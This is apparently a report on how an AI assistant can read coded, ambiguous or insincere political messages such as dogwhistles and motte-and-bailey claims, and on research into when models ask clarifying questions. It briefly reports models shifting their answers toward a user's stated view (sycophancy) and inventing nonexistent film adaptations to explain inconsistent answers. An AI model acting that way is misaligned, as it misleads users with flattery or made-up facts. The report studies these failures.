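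In the model, the speaker's score depends partly on how much each listener approves of the persona, weighted by how likely the listener thinks it is that the speaker holds it. If we count only that part, with +1 for an insider's approval and −1 for an outsider's disapproval, the phrase gains 25 points from the insiders and loses 5 from the outsiders, for a total of 20. Declaring the persona openly would gain 50 and lose 50. If the outsiders learn the code, they too become 50% sure, and the advantage disappears. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* therefore describes such phrases as having a life cycle in which their usefulness changes.

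Listeners who recognize coded language can still misjudge the speaker. In 2016, Jill Stein, the Green Party's presidential candidate, criticized agencies "tied to big pharma", a phrase common among opponents of vaccines. People online accused her of opposing vaccines, although she had said she thought they work.

"Billionaires shouldn't exist" and "Immigration is out of control" are too common to work well as coded language on their own, but a user can add a more suggestive sentence. "Billionaires shouldn't exist. The same few families own every bank" might be a complaint about concentrated ownership or an allusion to an old antisemitic myth. "Immigration is out of control. Somebody is bringing them in on purpose" might refer to employers and smugglers, or to a supposed plot to replace the population.

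### Retreating to a safer claim

A speaker can also hide behind a second claim instead of a second meaning. Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, called this a motte-and-bailey doctrine, after a type of medieval castle. People wanted to live in the bailey, a pleasant area of land protected only by a ditch or similar barrier. Under heavy attack, they retreated to the motte, a dank stone tower on a mound. In an argument, the bailey is the exciting claim that someone wants to make but can't defend well. The motte is the dull claim they fall back on when challenged. They return to the exciting claim once the critic leaves.

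The simplest version uses a single ambiguous sentence, which Shackel calls a Troll's Truism. In a later post on the blog Practical Ethics, he gives the example "morality is socially constructed". This sounds like a radical claim about right and wrong, but a speaker who is challenged can say they only meant that people's beliefs about right and wrong are socially constructed, which nobody disputes.

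Either user could do this. When challenged, someone who has argued for seizing every large fortune might say they only want the rich to pay the taxes they owe, and someone who has argued that immigrants are unwelcome might say they only want the state to know who enters. Careless charity makes this easier, because the assistant supplies the mild claim (the motte) for them.

Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) and earlier posts on the same blog helped popularize the motte-and-bailey idea, and the accusation is now easy to make. But Shackel's diagnosis requires "systematic vacillation", which a single message can't show. Even moving from a bold claim to a modest one proves little, since people clarify themselves and sometimes change their minds. Returning to the bold claim as if nobody had objected is stronger evidence.

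Shackel thinks it is fair to criticize people who declare allegiance to a doctrine, even if some of them defend only the motte while others advance the bailey. But a user who has typed one line hasn't declared allegiance to anything. If they say they want a wealth tax, an assistant shouldn't hold them responsible for a stranger's call for confiscation.

### Insincere questions and parody

People can also present a claim as a question and then say they were "just asking questions". According to the bookshop Tattered Cover's description, a later book by Saul calls this a figleaf, meaning something that gives an unacceptable message just enough cover for people to accept it. Another tactic, sealioning, is to wear people out by making endless polite requests for evidence and ignoring the answers. An assistant doesn't get tired, so it can answer the tenth request as calmly as the first and point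 out which ones it has already answered.

Insincere questions are hard to define without including sincere ones. *SuperGLUE* (2019), a set of language tests for AI, includes instructions for people labelling questions from the website Quora. They define an insincere question as one "intended to make a statement rather than look for helpful answers". They also list a basis in false information as a sign of insincerity, but misinformed people often want an answer. The instructions sensibly add that most questions are sincere.

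*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) has a similar problem. It proposes answering good-faith questions about conspiracy theories with an overview, and refusing or avoiding bad-faith ones. One of its examples of a bad-faith question is how much longer "they" can keep the conspiracy secret. A sincere believer might ask the same thing, and would probably see a refusal as part of the cover-up. *In Bad Faith* (2026), which had people and ChatGPT-4 label replies on social media, counts "broad unsupported statements" as a characteristic of bad faith. By that standard, both of this report's example messages are suspect, as is much ordinary political talk.

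The surrounding conversation sometimes helps clarify intent. *ControBench* (2026), a collection of online arguments, includes a reply that looks like a clarifying question but is an ironic trap, which a reader can detect only from the earlier messages.

Parody is also hard to recognize. According to Poe's law, readers can't reliably distinguish a parody of an extreme view from a sincere statement of it. Nathan Poe proposed it in an online discussion of creationism, saying that without a winking smiley or some other obvious joke, somebody would always mistake the parody for "the genuine article". Aikin (2012), in *Poe's Law, group polarization, and argumentative failure in religious and political discourse*, separates three versions:

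- People regularly mistake parodies of religious extremism for sincere statements.
- For every such parody online, there is a sincere page that is equally extreme.
- If a parody has no open sign that it is one, its content can't distinguish it from a sincere page.

Aikin's main example is the Landover Baptist Church, a parody website that receives many indignant letters from people who think it is real. Shackel's post on Practical Ethics ends by linking to the site's forum as a worrying example of someone misusing the motte-and-bailey idea. Commenters pointed out that the forum is satirical.

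*FakeSpotter* (2026), a tool for detecting misinformation, can flag ironic texts as uncertain but can't always tell them from misinformation, because both may use strong emotion, villains and untestable claims. Its developers consider this a limit of any system that sees only the wording.

Readers normally assume that people are sincere unless something signals otherwise, and an assistant can do the same. The second sentence signals a joke in both "Immigration is out of control. My dentist is Belgian" and "Billionaires shouldn't exist. I'm starting with the man who has two boats." Without such a signal, a sincere answer to a joke does little harm beyond being dull. It is riskier to assume that an extreme message must be a parody, or that any parody might as well be real. Aikin warns that people who invoke Poe's law are in effect calling their opponents indistinguishable from caricatures,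 which can entrench both sides.

### How well models detect hidden meanings

In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023), Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of more than 300 dogwhistles. GPT-3 recognized them unevenly, and many easily got past Perspective, an automated tool that scores comments for toxicity. According to the summary of this work in *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist slang, GPT-3 gave better explanations when it had more help, such as a definition of "dogwhistle".

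A glossary can't show whether someone is using a listed phrase as code, since a phrase like "inner city" can also simply refer to a place. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) addressed this by collecting 16,550 examples of coded use from sources such as Reddit and the Congressional Record. It also gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and Mixtral a definition and a sentence, and asked whether the sentence contained a dogwhistle. *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024) notes that *Silent Signals* and another English-language study did only small tests of whether models could spot new dogwhistles. That is a serious gap, because people have a reason to replace a code once outsiders know it.

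Newer models do fairly well on coded language in general, much of which isn't political. In *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether a text contained coded language 84% of the time when its instructions included a detailed classification of the ways people disguise meaning. That was about four percentage points better than with the best rival classification, and older methods stayed below 69%. Finding the coded words was harder. Even counting approximate matches, GPT-5.4 found 62% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 66% and DeepSeek V4 59%. A model may therefore correctly identify a message as coded but fail to identify the coded words.

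Models also differ in which mistakes they tend to make. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested them on Chinese online reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms, while a small Qwen model's flags were the most likely to be correct.

The system in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) correctly linked "crime rate" to a racist dogwhistle in one comment, but missed an insult to women in another because the text contained positive words about work, such as "promotion". In a third comment, it inferred a harmless scenario from "enjoy" and "facilities" and missed the malice about the persecution of a minority. It also made the opposite mistake, classifying an emphatic tone as hate speech.

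### False alarms

Some detectors react more to the mention of a group than to what the writer says about it. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found that Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful samples about gay people but also flagged 508 that weren't hateful, so about 85% of its alarms for this group were false. In one of the harmless samples, the writer called gay people awesome and was glad to be gay.

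*Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports the same weakness in commercial moderation services. The services relied so heavily on group names that they flagged harmless text containing those names, and struggled with hateful text that only implied the group or used an unfamiliar name for it. Some early language models had a similar problem. In *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024), Llama 2 and Mixtral often misjudged harmless sentences about sensitive subjects, such as a headline about vandals targeting the home of black women, but GPT-3.5 wasn't oversensitive.

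*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that the model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. But eight of these 13 false alarms involved slurs that members of the group have reclaimed, and the test included such sentences for only some groups. In comparisons of the same sentence across groups, the differences in false alarms shrank towards zero, but the differences in how often models missed real hate speech did not. So the group's name wasn't the main cause of the extra false alarms, but people who use reclaimed slurs can still be wrongly flagged.

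Models in that study also made errors on statements that quote hateful language to oppose it, at similar rates for every group. An assistant that makes the same errors could misjudge a user who pastes in an offensive placard to complain about it.

These tests mostly cover hate speech, and neither short message is close to that. But "immigration" is more closely associated with the groups in such tests than "billionaires" is, so a detector that relies on these associations might flag the message about immigration more readily, while missing the antisemitic reading of a remark about banking families.

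### What each mistake costs

An assistant that misses a hostile meaning in a private conversation usually does limited harm. The user gets a civil answer, perhaps with facts they didn't want, and nobody else sees the message. According to McCready, a dogwhistle depends on a mixed audience, and it becomes ordinary social signalling when there is only one listener. A user alone with an assistant therefore has less reason to use coded language than a politician on television, unless they do it out of habit, want to test the assistant, or hope to get past its safeguards.

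The harm is greater if the assistant agrees with the hidden claim or helps to publish it. The mistake then harms third parties, such as immigrants in the town where a leaflet circulates, or Jewish people when "billionaires" is code for them. The public may also lose trust in an assistant that writes such leaflets for anyone who asks politely.

When an assistant wrongly reads prejudice into a claim about, say, tax or visas, it mainly hurts the user, who now has to answer the accusation. Third parties seldom benefit, and some of the accused users will belong to the group the assistant meant to protect. Such mistakes can also damage public trust, particularly if they affect one political side more often. Because few people who send an ordinary slogan are hostile, even a fairly accurate detector would accuse many innocent users.

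A false accusation seems the worse mistake when a message is isolated and doesn't ask the assistant to write anything. A pattern across a conversation can reverse this. If a user keeps returning to the bankers' ancestry after getting an answer about bank ownership, or to immigrants' skin colour after getting one about visas, an innocent reading becomes much less likely. The assistant is also more likely to contribute to something harmful if it keeps going along. But the repetition has to concern the suspicious part, so five annoyed messages about the asylum backlog are evidence only of frustration with the backlog.

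### Replies that work under either reading

The assistant often doesn't need to decide what the user intends. It can respond to the content of the claim and give the relevant facts, including any that contradict the hidden message, without commenting on the user's motive.

If a user says that the same few families own every bank, the assistant could explain that large listed banks belong mostly to investment funds and many smaller shareholders. Families do own some private banks, but no small group of them controls the banking system. This reply tells a user worried about concentrated ownership who the owners are, while also correcting the antisemitic myth for a user alluding to it.

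If a user says that somebody is bringing immigrants in on purpose, the assistant could say that employers do lobby for visas, smugglers move people for money, and governments openly set many of the rules. It could add that there is no evidence of a secret plan to replace the population. The assistant accuses nobody in this reply, and the user can't complain that it attributed to them a view they didn't express.

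This approach also takes account of the Horton case, in which open discussion seemed to weaken the hidden message. The comparison is imperfect, because many voters didn't notice that the advertisement was influencing them, whereas a user who writes in code knows what they are doing. Stating the facts may not change that user's mind, but it denies them the endorsement they may have wanted.

The assistant should correct a hidden claim only when something in the user's wording raises it. If a user types only "Immigration is out of control", refuting replacement theories would mean lecturing them about a view they never stated. The same is true of warning about antisemitism when a user types only "Billionaires shouldn't exist".

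### When to name the hostile reading

Intent is clearest when users state their prejudice openly. If the first user adds that the bankers are all Jews and that this is the problem, or the second calls immigrants vermin, the assistant no longer has to infer what they mean. It should say plainly that the first claim is antisemitic and false, or that the second dehumanizes people, without looking for a kinder interpretation.

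A request for concealment makes the user's intent fairly clear. Someone who wants a slogan that "our people will understand" but nobody can object to is asking for a dogwhistle, whatever the slogan is about. The assistant can say so and decline to write it.

An assistant needs to take more care when a user repeatedly retreats from a bold claim to a modest one. If the user has done this twice and gone back to the bold claim each time, the assistant can point to the user's own sentences and say that the two claims differ. It can do this without calling the user dishonest, since people also switch between claims without noticing the difference.

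An assistant should sometimes mention a hostile reading without attributing it to the user. Suppose the user who remarked on banking families, or the one who said somebody was bringing immigrants in on purpose, wants to put the remark on a leaflet. The assistant should warn them that some readers will hear a conspiracy theory, and offer wording that names the banks' owners or the visa policy they object to. An innocent user will probably be glad of the warning, as Stein might have been before she said "big pharma". If a user insists on keeping the phrase after learning what it suggests, that is better evidence of their intent than the phrase alone.

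## Answering, asking or stating an assumption

Most people who type a short political claim know what they mean but haven't spelled it out, and they aren't trying to hide it. The assistant can guess without saying so, tell the user what it guessed, cover more than one possible meaning, or ask.

### The options

An assistant can guess silently, answering one reading without telling the user that it chose one. It can state its assumption by naming the reading it is answering, so that the user can correct it. It can also answer several readings in one reply, or ask a clarifying question before answering.

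| Option | "Billionaires shouldn't exist." | "Immigration is out of control." |
|---|---|---|
| Silent guess | Discusses what a wealth tax would raise | Discusses the asylum backlog |
| Stated assumption | Says it takes this as a point about taxes, then discusses them | Says it takes this as a point about border procedures, then discusses them |
| Several readings | Discusses taxes, then the economic system | Discusses procedures, then total numbers |
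| Clarifying question | "Do you mean taxes or the system as a whole?" | "Do you mean how the border is run or how many people come?" |

An assistant can also mix these, for example by answering two readings briefly and ending with a question.

When the assistant correctly guesses what the user means without stating its assumption, the answer is hard to improve on, because the user gets what they wanted and nothing else. But a wrong guess can confuse the user. For example, a user who meant total immigration but gets three paragraphs about asylum interviews may think the assistant is dodging the subject, when it has only read the claim differently.

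### When a question is worth its cost

Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for how much better someone can expect to do after learning something. By this standard, an assistant should ask what the user means when the expected gain from knowing outweighs the downsides of asking, which include taking the user's time, irritating them, and risking that they give up.

In the invented probabilities for "Billionaires shouldn't exist", there is a 52% chance that the user means taxes should be higher, a 39% chance that they mean the economy is unjust and a 9% chance that they mean wealth should be seized. Suppose a reply is worth 1 if it fits what the user meant and 0 if it doesn't.

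- If the assistant silently guesses that the user means taxes, the expected value is 0.52.
- If it covers taxes and the economic system, the reply is longer and half of it is beside the point, so suppose it is worth 0.8 when either reading is right. The expected value is (0.52 + 0.39) × 0.8, or 0.73.
- If it asks and then answers the right reading, the value is 1 minus the cost of asking.

Asking is therefore better only if its drawbacks amount to less than 0.27, or about a quarter of the value of a perfect reply. The same invented figures give the same result for "Immigration is out of control."

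The result depends on the assumption that the longer reply is worth 0.8 to a user whose reading it covers. If that value were below 0.57, the assistant would do better to guess. Covering all three readings would be better only if that reply were worth more than 0.73 to everyone. Every user would also see a passage about confiscating fortunes, or about not wanting immigrants, when only 9% had that in mind.

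A wrong guess may offend the user as well as waste a reply. If a miss therefore scores −1, a silent guess has an expected score of only 0.04, and covering two readings has an expected score of 0.64. Asking is then the best option if the penalty for asking is below 0.36.

Context can make a clarifying question unnecessary. When the user added "What tax rate would that take?", the probabilities of the three readings became 78%, 20% and 2%. Guessing and covering two readings are now each worth about 0.78, so asking is better only if the inconvenience to the user is less than 0.22. That inconvenience is probably greater than before, because people who have just asked something tend to want an answer.

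The calculation overstates the value of asking in one respect. It assumes that the assistant can write a perfect reply once it knows the content, but the user's purpose may still be unclear. In the earlier example, where users wanted objections or figures or were venting, the best guess at both content and purpose was right for five people in 23, or 22%. Learning the content would raise that to 42%, while learning the purpose would raise it to 52%. So asking "Would you like the arguments or the figures?" could be more useful than asking "Do you mean taxes or the system as a whole?" This doesn't hold when a single reply can serve several purposes at once, as a good one sometimes can.

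### Letting the user correct the answer

In a chat, the user can reply to a wrong answer. A stated assumption makes this easier, since it tells them what to correct.

Suppose that correcting the assistant and answering its question each reduce the value to the user by 0.2. If every misread user corrects the assistant, stating an assumption is worth 0.52 + 0.48 × 0.8, or 0.90. Asking first is worth only 0.80, because every user has to answer a question, including the 52% whom the assistant would have understood anyway. If only half of the misread users correct the assistant, stating an assumption is worth 0.71. It is better than asking only if at least about three-quarters of them correct it.

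Covering two readings and then asking whether the user meant something else is a safer choice, because an assistant that only asks gives nothing to a user who doesn't answer. If the remaining 9% answer the question, the total is 0.80, the same as asking first. If nobody answers, the reply is still worth 0.73.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, turned this kind of calculation into a working method. Before each reply, it goes through four steps:

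1. A language model proposes several things the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation so far.
2. It drafts possible answers and estimates how good each would be for each of those intentions.
3. It drafts possible questions, simulates what the user would say to each, and estimates how good its answer would be after hearing that.
4. It asks only if the expected value of asking, minus the cost to the user of reading the question and writing an answer, is higher than the value of answering now.

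The length penalty is zero for messages within a set word limit and rises with each message's length beyond it. When users can correct an answer, the method also takes into account the information the correction would provide.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the new method on ambiguous factual questions and on simulated household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone who prefers non-dairy milk. In the household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59% of the person's preferences when its instructions included examples of other people's preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The new method beat a policy of always asking by about six percentage points.

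For the factual questions, the researchers compared conversations that ended with the assistant's answer to ones in which the user could correct it. When corrections were possible, the new method often rated asking a question as no better than answering and waiting for a correction. In a comparison using a small Llama model, it was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the others needed more.

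These users were language models, which reliably object to a wrong answer. A person who feels that the assistant has misjudged their politics may just close the window. The finding still supports stating an assumption when a mistake is easy to fix, and OpenAI's rules for its models also encourage this.

### How often models ask

Models seldom ask clarifying questions on their own. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for instance, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified many of the ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80%. When simply given the questions, the models typically gave an answer in more than 95% of their replies. The Claude models asked clarifying questions most often, but in at most about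 5% of cases.

The models may have recognized ambiguity less often than these figures suggest, since many of them also labelled clear questions as ambiguous. They were also old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the newest. The models asked for clarification even less often when they received relevant Wikipedia passages with the question. An assistant that searches the web after reading "Immigration is out of control" will find plenty of statistics, and may treat them as evidence of what the user wants.

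Newer models behave similarly. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and two smaller models on ambiguous trivia questions, database queries and requests for charts. A simulated user had one meaning in mind and revealed each part of it only when the model asked about that part or got it wrong. The models mostly tried to answer at once when given no hint that the requests were ambiguous. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, only 19 to 38% of conversations, depending on the type of request, contained no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions.

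Longer reasoning doesn't seem to make models ask more clarifying questions. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), a test of ambiguous programming requests, nearly all models asked fewer questions than the task required. Extra reasoning improved their code but didn't lead them to ask more. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models asked less as their reasoning effort increased. A model that reasons at length about "Billionaires shouldn't exist" may therefore write a more polished essay on wealth taxes without considering whether the user wanted one.

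Models differ in how often they ask questions during longer tasks. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports on 300 sessions of simulated office work with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

The first two models had taken an average of 43% and 50% of their steps by the time they asked, which is late if they don't know what the user is trying to achieve. In a separate experiment, the researchers supplied the missing information at fixed points. On one set of tasks with an unclear goal, models succeeded in at least one of three attempts 40% of the time without the information, 78% if it came after a tenth of the work, and 50% if it came after three-tenths. By seven-tenths of the way through, it no longer helped.

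When a user states an opinion in one line, the assistant loses little by answering before it asks what they mean. But if the user types "Immigration is out of control. Write me a ten-page briefing," then before starting, the assistant should ask whether the briefing is about immigration procedures or the number of immigrants. The same applies to a long briefing on why billionaires shouldn't exist, which could be about tax law or capitalism.

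### What happens when models ask more

Telling a model to ask whenever it notices ambiguity creates other problems. When Dutta and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 this instruction for the trivia questions, wrong assumptions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83 and the average conversation grew from 1.9 to 4.2 turns. The share of clean conversations fell from 32% to 25%, and final answers were slightly less accurate.

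The instruction worked better for charts, raising the share of clean conversations from 20% to 30%. GPT-5.4 had made the most wrong assumptions on charts, so this fits the value-of-information rule that a question is more useful when the guess it replaces is worse. The researchers also had an automated tool review 600 conversations for recurring mistakes and write more careful instructions. Those instructions produced the highest share of clean conversations on all three types of request, but the best result was only 45%.

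Models can also keep asking questions when a user doesn't want to be asked. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,120 short dialogues with six kinds of simulated user, including people who give vague, contradictory or irrelevant replies. At each point, a model had to choose between asking and answering. The ten models tended to answer too early as the dialogues got longer, but many kept asking when a user refused to clarify or told them to proceed. With these users, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly 14.5% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 36% and GPT-4.1 41%.

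Someone who types a political opinion and answers a clarifying question with "I'm just saying" has more or less declined to answer, so a second question would be badly timed. The assistant can respond briefly to the opinion's most likely meaning or let the matter drop.

Luo and colleagues also had a language model rate the clarifying questions. The ratings were highest when an obvious detail was missing and lower when the question had to uncover an abstract intention or an unstated preference. A short political claim is usually one of the harder cases, so questions that work well for train bookings may not work as well for it.

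A model can reach the right answer but ask too many questions along the way, so counting correct answers isn't enough to show whether it asks well. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) measures regret, which is how far a model's conversation falls short of the best one available when asking counts against the score. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest regret, followed by GPT-4.1, which is much older and doesn't use extended reasoning. K2-Think V2 often succeeded in the end but scored badly because it took too many turns.

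### Choosing what to ask

Some researchers train models to ask questions that reduce uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model according to how much the user's answer raised the probability it assigned to the user's true goal. Not asking earned zero, so the model had no reason to ask needless questions. During training, the simulated user revealed information only in response to specific, relevant questions, so that the model could not earn rewards for vague ones such as "Can you tell me more?"

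The trained model then helped five other models with simulated retail and airline tasks. Their average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with about 1.2 questions per task. In an experiment that varied the maximum number of questions, success rose at first and then levelled off or fell. Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding questions that a language model judged to be good. With one of the five models, this cut success on the airline tasks from 14% to 8%, which suggests that questions that seem sensible can still hinder a task.

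A question is worth asking only if the answer would change what the assistant writes, not simply because it would reduce uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that a question can reveal a lot about a user without improving the answer. Asking whether a user has ever met a billionaire or lives near a border, for example, might do this. They compared their method with a version that valued information for its own sake. With GPT-5.4-mini, that version was about as accurate but asked between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many questions.

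An assistant can also look for ambiguity in its own possible replies. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), Baan, Aziz and colleagues had six models write ten answers to the same question, read all ten, and then decide whether to answer, ask, or admit that they didn't know. By default, the models asked or declined to answer on only 3% of questions. The best version of the method for each model raised accuracy by an average of 18.5 percentage points. Some of this gain came from leaving declined questions out of the accuracy score, which was the main source of improvement for the Qwen models.

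Suppose an assistant drafts ten replies to "Immigration is out of control," and six discuss the asylum backlog while four discuss total numbers. That split is good evidence that the message is ambiguous, and it shows the assistant which readings to offer. But if all ten drafts argue against prejudice, the assistant will look certain when it has only attributed the same extreme view to the user ten times. Writing more drafts might repeat the mistake.

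The models in this experiment sometimes made the opposite mistake and treated clear questions as ambiguous. When their ten answers named different actors for one role, some models invented extra film adaptations to explain the disagreement. An assistant could similarly ask a user to choose between two positions that hardly anyone distinguishes, such as "a wealth tax" and "a levy on net assets", which would only puzzle most people.

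Baan and colleagues also asked the models for short answers, which hardly affected accuracy. But the short answers often left out phrases showing how the model had understood the question, such as which sport's World Cup it meant. An assistant told to be brief may likewise cut "If you mean the asylum system" and keep the statistics, so the user can't see that it made an assumption. It should cut most other material before a phrase like that.

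Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Is a Clarification?* that ambiguity depends partly on the model. Their example is the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, which was Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. On their account, a model with information about both films should ask which one the user means. A model with information about only one has no alternative to offer, so it should answer, and a model with information about neither should say so.

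To find out which answers a model really has, the method prompts it to list all the plausible ones. For each answer, the model rewrites the question so that only that answer fits. The method then poses each rewritten question to the model several times and keeps the answer if the model reliably gives it. In tests on models including GPT-5.5, this recovered the right set of answers better than the alternatives in seven of 12 comparisons.

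Tang and colleagues' rule for when to answer doesn't carry over well to political claims. A model that generates only one reading of "Billionaires shouldn't exist" would answer confidently, even though the user might have meant something else. But they also treat two clarified questions as equivalent if both lead to the same answer, which is useful here. If the assistant would write the same paragraph for a user who wants a wealth tax and one who wants a higher inheritance tax, it doesn't need to ask which they meant. It only needs to distinguish readings that call for different replies, such as whether a claim about immigration concerns border procedures or total numbers.

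### How people react to being asked

Real people, unlike simulated users, can get annoyed by questions. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 180 people who used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or a flat. Half answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences before the assistant made a recommendation, and half got a recommendation immediately. On a seven-point scale, the people who answered questions were more satisfied (5.3 against 4.9) and felt that the assistant better understood what mattered to them (5.4 against 4.9). Only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort.

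People who had answered questions also checked the recommendations less, spending an average of 55 seconds reading each one, compared with 81 seconds in the other group. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke one of the stated requirements, for instance by having a lock arrive after the deadline for installing it. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of these faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They were most likely to accept a fault in the part of the decision that the assistant had asked about.

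The recommendations also followed the preferences people had just given, so Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether the questions or the better fit made people less careful. Either way, a user who has explained that they meant the asylum backlog may be too ready to believe the figures that follow. The assistant should check those figures at least as carefully as if it hadn't asked.

A user may not notice an assistant's question. In a small study of health chats, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), six people preferred an assistant that asked for more context, three preferred one that didn't, and one had no preference. But only one person in ten directly answered its questions. Others said they hadn't always noticed them or hadn't thought they mattered. The replies were long, and the questions sometimes came in the middle. In an earlier study with shorter replies, nearly everyone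 answered. An assistant that wants to know what a user means should ask one question, in a short reply, where the user will see it.

### Asking about content and asking about motive

In nearly all this research, the missing detail is something like the year of a film, a delivery date or the format of a chart. Users are unlikely to feel accused when an assistant asks which *Jungle Book* they mean. None of these experiments measured how people react when an assistant questions a political opinion, so the satisfaction that Zheng and colleagues found may not carry over. Asking is probably riskier when the topic is political, and the risk depends heavily on the question.

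An assistant can ask about the content of the claim, as in "Do you mean taxes or the system as a whole?" This implies that a reasonable person could mean either, and the assistant can use either answer to decide what to write next. For the other user, the equivalent question is "Do you mean how the border is run or how many people come?"

"Why do you say that?" is usually a question about motive. A friend can ask it with obvious curiosity, but on a screen it can sound like a demand that the user justify themselves, and the user may suspect there is a wrong answer. Even a long answer may not help the assistant, which seldom needs to know the motive. By the value-of-information rule, the question is then not worth asking, because it puts a heavy burden on the user and gives the assistant almost no useful information.

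"Why do you say that?" can also be a request for the user's reasons, which is reasonable once a discussion is under way. The assistant can avoid confusion by asking a more specific question, such as "Which effects of large fortunes worry you most?" or "Which part of the system do you think is failing?" If it needs background, it can ask whether something in the news prompted the message. Learning that the user had read about a hotel housing asylum seekers, or a billionaire buying a newspaper, would help it interpret the claim without asking the user to defend anything. If a user seems distressed, the assistant has more reason to ask directly what has happened to them.

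An assistant that asks about content can still insult the user through the options it offers. If it asks "Do you mean that the border is badly run, or that you don't want immigrants here?", it shows that it considers the hostile reading a serious possibility. "Do you want higher taxes, or should the state take everything they own?" has the same problem. The assistant loses little by leaving out the extreme options, because a user who holds such a view can say so, particularly if the question ends with "or something else?"

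The assistant also has to be consistent about which users it asks for clarification. If it answers "Billionaires shouldn't exist" straight away but asks the other user what they mean by "out of control," it treats one opinion as normal and the other as suspect, even if the question is polite. The reverse would be just as unfair. When the two messages are equally unclear and nothing else in the conversation distinguishes them, the assistant should either answer both users first or ask both a question.

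## Wording a reply that neither adopts nor dismisses the framing

An assistant can understand what a user meant and still word its reply badly. It may adopt the claim's loaded terms and assumptions, so the answer leans the same way as the user. Or it may signal disapproval by putting the user's words in scare quotes, adding a moral reminder, or labelling the user's politics. Both mistakes are easy to make when replying to claims like "Billionaires shouldn't exist" or "Immigration is out of control".

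### Taking over the user's terms

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) measured how much the wording of a political question changes a model's answer. They asked ten models about ten topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. In one experiment, they wrote each question twice, with the same policy but different contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". In another, they changed the assumption built into the question. For example, they asked how immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and in a different version they asked, "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?"

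The models either chose an answer on a five-point scale or wrote up to 50 words, which other models scored on the same scale. Swapping the terms moved the average answer by 0.74 points, and changing the assumption moved it by 1.14. All ten models' answers moved towards the side whose wording they had been given.

Changing only the terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven models with public weights and 4.2% for the three closed models. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs on multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%.

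Contested terms had their smallest effect on immigration, at 0.28 points, compared with 1.10 for the war in Gaza. Taxes on wealth weren't among the topics. The result for assumptions is a little hard to interpret, because a model asked how immigration takes jobs will naturally list some ways. But a user reading that list may well conclude that the assistant accepts the premise. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues didn't test a remedy.

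Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, did test one, for a simpler kind of pressure. They took contentious questions such as "Do video games make kids smarter?" and added a remark like "It is certainly the case" or "It is certainly not the case." The remark contains no evidence, so it shouldn't change the answer. Their score compares how often a model says yes in the two conditions:

S = log₁₀ [P(yes | user leans yes) / P(yes | user leans no)]

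A score of 0 means the remark made no difference, and a score of 1 means yes answers were ten times as common when the user leaned that way. On the debate questions, Llama 4 Scout averaged 0.64 and Gemma 3 averaged 0.66, so their yes answers were more than four times as common. Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted very slightly away from the user's view. The models generally shifted further toward the user's view when the user sounded more certain. Bhalla and Gligorić also cite an experiment by Dubois and colleagues that found much more sycophancy after statements than after questions, and both short messages are statements.

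Telling the models not to be sycophantic was unreliable. It made Llama more sycophantic, and it made two Claude models disagree with users more than they otherwise would have. A better method gave the models ten worked examples and had them go through five steps:

1. Identify what the user's remark suggests.
2. Consider what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite.
3. Answer from general knowledge.
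4. Answer as if the user had suggested nothing.
5. Weigh these answers and choose a final one.

This brought most scores close to zero. When the user sounded certain, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02, although Gemma's was still 0.37 and Claude Haiku became more contrary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to real evidence.

The models gave only one-word answers, so the method may not work as well for paragraphs. But an assistant can easily use the second step. Before replying to "Immigration is out of control", it can consider what it would tell someone who typed "Immigration is under control". For the other user, the opposite claim would be "Billionaires are good for the country". The replies to two opposite claims might start in different places, but they should give the same facts.

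### Signalling disapproval

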